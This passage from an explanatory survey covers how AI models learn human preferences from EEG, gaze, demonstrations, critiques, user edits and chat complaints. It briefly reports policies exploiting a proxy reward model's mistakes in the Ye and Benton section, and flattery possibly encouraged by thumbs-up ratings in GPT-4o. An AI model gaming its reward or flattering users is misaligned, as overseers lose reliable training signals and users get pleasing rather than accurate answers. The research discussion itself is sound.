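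The researchers analysed two seconds of EEG from each trial, ending 0.3 seconds before the button press to keep out signals from the hand movement. The best classifier predicted the answer correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But participants rated every image twice, and the study excluded images they rated inconsistently. These were probably the hardest cases, so accuracy in ordinary use would be lower.

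Zhang and colleagues then used the signal to steer image generators without retraining them. If the EEG suggested that the user was dissatisfied, a language model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator produced a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%, and the average rating rose from 3.67 to 4.16 out of 5. With Stable Diffusion XL, an older open model, the share rose from 3% to 28%.

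These gains measure the final image's improvement over the first attempt, not over the same number of rewrites without EEG. If each new GPT-4o image had an independent 65% chance of satisfying the user, at least one of two images would succeed 88% of the time, and at least one of three 96% of the time. The EEG signal also indicated only whether to continue, and any advice about what to change came from the language model.

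A button would provide the same instruction more reliably for anyone who can press one. The researchers mainly want to help people who can't, such as those with severe motor impairments, but all ten participants were healthy, so it is still unknown whether the method works for its intended users.

### Large recordings, few relevant bits

Two seconds of EEG from 64 electrodes, each sampled 1,000 times a second, contain 128,000 readings. If a prediction based on them is right 81% of the time, it carries about 0.29 bits of information on the person's answer. The mouse and gaze data contain hundreds of positions per minute, but a prediction that is right 61 to 64% of the time carries only 0.03 to 0.06 bits. A classifier's confidence would add a little to these figures.

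By this measure, neither recording can do better than the person's own answer, because both studies used that answer as the standard. Recordings are more promising where people give no answer. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users rate chatbot responses. At 2%, 100 users would give two ratings, which could carry at most two bits in total, while mouse and gaze recordings from all 100 might carry three to six.

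Response times and mouse movements need no extra equipment or effort, but webcam gaze tracking requires calibration at the start of each session and is unreliable with poor cameras. The EEG sessions took about an hour and a half in a laboratory, with rests to keep participants alert. At 0.29 bits per image, a session of 130 images would supply about 38 bits.

Signals that people give without effort are also easy to collect without their knowledge. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, stored no video and removed workers' identities, but they warn that their results might encourage companies to track users without their consent. Zhang and colleagues call for encryption, informed consent and safeguards against decoding private thoughts and emotions from EEG. Very little of a recording concerns the preference, and the rest may reveal things the person never meant to share. A company that needs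 only the predicted preference could compute it on the user's device and delete the recording.

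## Demonstrations, edits and written feedback

Researchers record people's gaze and brain activity to try to learn more about their preferences than they have expressed. Developers can also let people express more by having them show the model a good answer, correct a bad one or explain what is wrong with it. These signals look very different from a preference label, but one formula can describe them all.

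### Every kind of feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. To learn from it, a developer has to specify what the person could have chosen, and a grounding function that links each option to a behaviour. The person then chooses option c with probability

P(c) = e^(β r(c)) / (the sum of e^(β r(c′)) over all options c′)

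where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for. The rationality coefficient β scales rewards much as the attention multiplier does, and a person with a very large β almost always chooses the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback to a robot | What the person could have chosen | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two movements | The chosen movement |
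| Demonstration | Any movement | The movement shown |
| Physical correction | Any push | The planned movement, bent to fit the push |
| Instruction | Any instruction | Any movement that obeys it |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |

Considering what a person could have said instead can reveal information that a literal reading misses. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by standing still. But someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have told it to, so the robot can infer that it should go somewhere.

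A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison because the person chooses from more options. Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug. If a person compares two routes that both reach the goal, one across the rug and one around it, the robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person demonstrates the route around the rug, they have chosen it over every other route, including those that miss the goal, so the robot learns about both. A choice among 1,000 equally likely routes could carry about 10 bits, compared with one bit for a comparison.

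A written answer is also a demonstration, chosen from all the texts the annotator could have written. Its weakness is that the developer never sees this set of options and may misjudge it. If an annotator writes a dull poem because they can't write a better one, a developer who assumes they could have written anything will infer that they like dull poems.

### When a comparison says more

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that demonstrations carry more information than comparisons when people choose well, but less when they make many mistakes. This was true even when β was the same for both.

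A small example shows why. A robot has to deliver a parcel to one of four doors but has no information about which one is correct. There are 100 possible routes, one to each door and 96 that reach no door. The route to the correct door has a reward of 1, and all the others have 0. A person can either demonstrate a route or compare two of the routes that reach a door.

| β | Chance of demonstrating the right route | Bits from a demonstration | Chance of choosing the right route in a comparison that includes it | Bits from a comparison |
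|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.07 | 88% | 0.24 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.61 | 98% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 97% | 1.93 | 99.97% | 0.50 |

When β is 2, the demonstrator usually takes one of the 96 useless routes, which gives the robot no information. A comparison can leave those routes out. When β is 8, the demonstration is almost enough to identify the right door, while half of all comparisons don't include that door.

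A person's β may also vary with the kind of feedback. It is probably lower for written answers than for comparisons, which are easier to get right. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because the learner becomes too confident in people's mistakes. In a study with seven people, the controls were made slippery so that demonstrations would be difficult. Estimating β from each person's earlier feedback gave better reward estimates than assuming β = 1, especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

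In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked best early on, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it. Developers of language models often work in this order, training on written answers before comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating this order as a general rule, because the best order depends on how well people can demonstrate the task.

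### Six kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, which simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and driving. The six were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave a score to a group of similar situations and actions, such as "leaning forward while running". For each kind, the researchers generated about 10,000 items, trained a reward model on them and then used its scores to train a policy.

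Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations were best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, reward models trained on descriptions lost less accuracy than those trained on ratings or comparisons.

The descriptions had an unusual advantage because the simulator gave the exact average of the true rewards of everything in a group, which no person could do. The experiment also gave each kind of feedback the same number of items, even though a person can compare two movements much faster than demonstrate one.

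Combining all six kinds of feedback by averaging their reward models worked as well as the best single kind in one running task, but no better than a typical kind in a walking task. The rewards learned from demonstrations correlated poorly with the true reward, yet a simulated humanoid trained on them reached nearly expert level, so a reward model's accuracy was a poor guide to how useful it was for training.

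### What a critique contains

A written critique carries much more information than any of these signals. A 100-word critique has about 600 characters, and English text carries roughly one bit per character for a reader who is good at predicting it. The critique therefore carries about 600 bits, as much as about 1,700 preference labels at 0.36 bits each.

But much of this information is about wording rather than the reward, since two annotators with the same complaint will phrase it differently. If someone who knew exactly what an annotator wanted would still have 580 bits of uncertainty about the wording, the critique would carry only 20 bits about the reward.

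Those few bits can be unusually valuable. In the rice example, an annotator critiquing response A could write that a week is too long to keep cooked rice but that the storage tips are useful. This separates two features that a label combines, which no number of labels on the same pair could do.

A model also has to interpret the critique. "Too long" could mean that this answer needs cutting, that simple questions need short answers, or that the annotator always prefers brevity. A model that misreads an accurate critique could learn the wrong lesson. Critiques can also be wrong, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with language feedback, warns that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately.

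People don't always know their own reasons either. In Wu's experiment on swapped choices, some participants justified a response they had rejected. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare situations in which an AI model might offer to draft a text. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no effect on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Predictions from their stated preferences were right 57.7% of the time, compared with 61.3% for predictions from their behaviour. The stated preferences were general, and people may be more reliable when they point to a specific fault in a text.

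### Training with an expert's critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested whether critiques could reduce the amount of expert feedback needed for training. They used two tasks whose results no program can check. In one, the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment.

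Stronger models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each response and then scored it out of 100. Ye and Benton first had them score every response during training, which took on the order of 100,000 samples and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then compared methods that needed less expert input against these gains, so a method that raised story scores by 19.5 points would recover 50% of the possible improvement.

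The cheaper methods use a proxy, a reward model built from the same small model as the policy. They repeat a cycle:

1. The expert critiques and scores a batch of the policy's current responses.
2. The developer updates the proxy to judge more like the expert.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores. At first its responses also improve by the expert's standards, but eventually it learns to exploit the proxy's mistakes.
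4. The developer pauses training, and the expert judges a fresh batch.

Ye and Benton updated the proxy in two ways. The first changed only its prompt, usually by adding a marking guide that the expert had written from ten graded examples. The second fine-tuned the proxy to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores.

| Method | Improvement recovered, stories | Improvement recovered, plans |
|---|---|---|
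| Proxy with the expert's original instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy with marking guides | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a smaller set of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on a larger set of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

The marking guides helped with stories but not with plans, where Haiku did as well with the expert's original instructions. Fine-tuning worked for both. Fresh critiques also mattered. When Ye and Benton retrained the story policy from scratch, proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full improvement, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on the untrained model's stories, did not.

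To test the value of the written critiques, they trained another proxy for stories on the scores alone, using as many samples as the larger set of critiques. The policy learned to exploit this proxy within 200 training steps in every round. They also gave a proxy the critiques without the scores, and it did as well as one trained on the same number of samples with both.

Critiques therefore seem to make the proxy harder to exploit, but some of the benefit may come from the proxy's reasoning rather than from information in the expert's text. A proxy trained on critiques reasons about a story before scoring it, while the scores-only proxy outputs a number directly. Testing a proxy that wrote its own critiques but learned only from the expert's scores would help to separate the two effects.

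Ye and Benton also tried to choose more informative responses for the expert to critique. One rule picked responses that the proxy scored inconsistently, and another picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither rule brought the proxy closer to the expert than random choice. Results differed more between two marking guides written from the same examples than between the selection rules on average. These tests covered only prompts built from a handful of examples, so choosing responses this way might still help when fine-tuning on thousands.

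### Human critics and their time

The savings would probably be smaller with human experts. The expert model's preferences were consistent, and its instructions spelled out some of them, such as a dislike of clichés. Its repeated scores for the same story typically varied by only 4 or 5 points. A group of human critics would disagree more, with some praising what others criticised. The same expert model also judged the results, so the experiment shows that the policies learned to match that model's preferences. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

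There is some evidence that human critiques are useful. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training reward models that write a critique before choosing a response. On HelpSteer3, these models did better when training rewarded them for making the same main arguments as human annotators, and not only for choosing correctly. The advantage appeared after about 70 training steps and lasted until the end of training. The result doesn't show how many labels a critique can replace.

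Counting samples also leaves out the extra time a critique takes. At 240 words a minute, a person needs about four minutes to read a 1,000-word story. If they need another minute to choose a score and ten more to write a useful critique, a score alone takes about five minutes and a score with a critique takes about 15.

| Method for the story task | Expert samples | Hours of expert time |
|---|---|---|
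| A score for every response | 150,000 | 12,500 |
| Larger set of critiques (100% of the improvement) | 50,000 | 12,500 |
| Smaller set of critiques (about 80%) | 7,500 | 1,875 |

These sample counts follow from the reported savings. On these assumptions, the method that recovers the full improvement saves no time. The smaller set cuts the time by a factor of almost seven, to about a year of one person's work. If critiques took half an hour to write, the saving would fall to a factor of three.

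Even this comparison favors critiques, because few developers would ask a person to score 150,000 responses. They would normally train a reward model on far fewer labels. Whether critiques are worth the time depends on how they compare with an ordinary reward model trained on the same number of hours of human work, and Ye and Benton did not measure this.

### Learning to do better the first time

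Critiques can also help the policy directly. The policy learns almost nothing from right-or-wrong verdicts when nearly every attempt fails, but a critique of a failed attempt can show how to fix it. However, users want a good answer on the first attempt, without having to write a critique.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that simply training a model to revise its answers usually improved the revisions but not the first attempts. They developed two methods to turn critiques into better first attempts:

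- **Self-distillation:** The policy answers, reads a critique and revises its answer. Training then makes it more likely to give a successful revision in response to the original prompt, without the critique.
- **Feedback modelling:** Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to predict what the critic will write about each attempt, so it also learns from attempts that earn no reward.

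Self-distillation needs a suitable baseline for scoring revisions. If 95% of revisions are correct, all eight revisions in a group will be correct 66% of the time, and comparing them with their own average would then produce no learning signal. Song and colleagues instead compare revisions with the average first attempt. If only 20% of first attempts are correct, each correct revision scores 0.8 above that average, and the policy keeps learning until its first attempts are as good as its revisions.

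They trained Llama-3.1-8B on logic puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. For first attempts, the table shows the percentage correct on puzzles and mathematics and a score out of 10 for writing.

| Task | Before training | Rewards only | Ordinary training to revise | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
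| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| WritingBench | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.4 |

The gains were large on puzzles and stories, where the test closely resembled the training tasks, and much smaller on mathematics. The improvement on AIME, which has only 30 problems, was about one problem. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, self-distillation did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered.

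A critic about 30 times the size of the policy could also pass on knowledge that the policy lacked, such as how to solve a puzzle, which is closer to teaching than to expressing a preference. A human critic could do the same only in subjects they know well, and would have to keep writing critiques as the policy changed during training. The creative writing results are more relevant to learning human preferences, but AI models judged those too.

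### Three ways to read an edit

People who use AI models for writing or programming often correct the output because they need it to be right, which gives the developer free feedback. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit can serve as three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration, the two versions together show a preference for the edited one, and the amount of editing measures how bad the original was.

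An edit also shows where the problem is. If a user changes "up to a week" to "three or four days" in response A and keeps the friendly tips, the two versions differ only in the storage time, so the preference for the edited version can't be due to tone or length.

Which reading works best depends on how thoroughly people edit. Suppose a user has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal text, whatever draft they start from. Misra and colleagues prove that

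distance from ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance from ideal before editing

Here distance means the total variation between the edited texts and the texts an ideal policy would write. Imitating the edited texts works well if γ is 0.9, because editing then removes at least 90% of the distance. If γ is 0.1, the edited texts may still be far from ideal, and imitation would copy their faults. Treating edits as preferences avoids this problem, because a partly corrected text is still better than the draft, but it requires data that cover enough of the responses the policy might give.

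The proof assumes that people are more likely to edit a worse text into a better one than the reverse, with odds that depend on the difference in quality. Under this assumption, the resulting preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Misra and colleagues tested the theory on summaries and emails, using a language model to simulate users with hidden preferences such as "bullet points" or "brief". Thorough users corrected everything they disliked, while partial users corrected only some of it. Policies trained on either group's edits then wrote drafts for thorough users. The table shows how much those users changed relative to the draft's length, so lower numbers are better.

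| Training data | No training | Imitation | DPO | Imitation and DPO combined | Switching between policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, thorough users | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, partial users | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Emails, thorough users | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Emails, partial users | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

As predicted, imitation was worse than DPO when it learned from partial users. With thorough users, imitation did better on summaries and DPO did better on emails. The combined method was much better than either on summaries, but with partial users it barely improved emails. The last method tries all the trained policies on new users and increasingly picks the one whose drafts they edit least. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures.

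Real edits are harder to interpret. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. People made far fewer and smaller edits than the researchers expected. They may have been satisfied, or they may have decided that further changes weren't worth the effort. In the second case, a developer who treats every unedited draft as ideal would be misled.

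Some edits also depend on facts that the model never had. A doctor might add something a patient said after the model drafted the notes, and a model trained to imitate this edit would learn to invent details. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), which examines clinicians' edits to medical documents, cautions against treating all such edits as correct examples to imitate.

### Complaints in ordinary conversations

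Chatbot users also give feedback without being asked, by rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake or thanking the model. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 108 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, 109 of 111 messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

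This feedback is plentiful but noisy. When searching whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. Praise was particularly unreliable. In LMSYS, it often came from users who were pleased that the model had complied with a harmful request. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise could become less safe, much as thumbs-up ratings may have encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

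Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. For 20,000 conversations in which a user had been dissatisfied, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new response to the user's earlier request, either with or without seeing the complaint. They trained two small models to imitate the new responses. MT-Bench contains 80 short sets of questions, while WildBench contains longer and more complex requests from real users.

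| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved three of the four results on MT-Bench but lowered all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. A comparison of the new responses supports this. A reward model preferred the response written with the complaint 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. The complaint often added a new requirement, and training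 taught the models to meet requirements that nobody had stated yet.

In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used complaints to build preference pairs. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of their roughly 89,000 conversations and satisfaction in 5%. The response that the user complained about became the rejected one in the pair. For the chosen one, the policy wrote a new response after seeing the complaint, and did so again in each round of training. They assumed the new response was better, but no user confirmed this.

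After two rounds on all the complaints, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another test with an AI judge, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a correction for answer length, the win rate rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so about two-thirds of the uncorrected gain seems to have come from longer answers.
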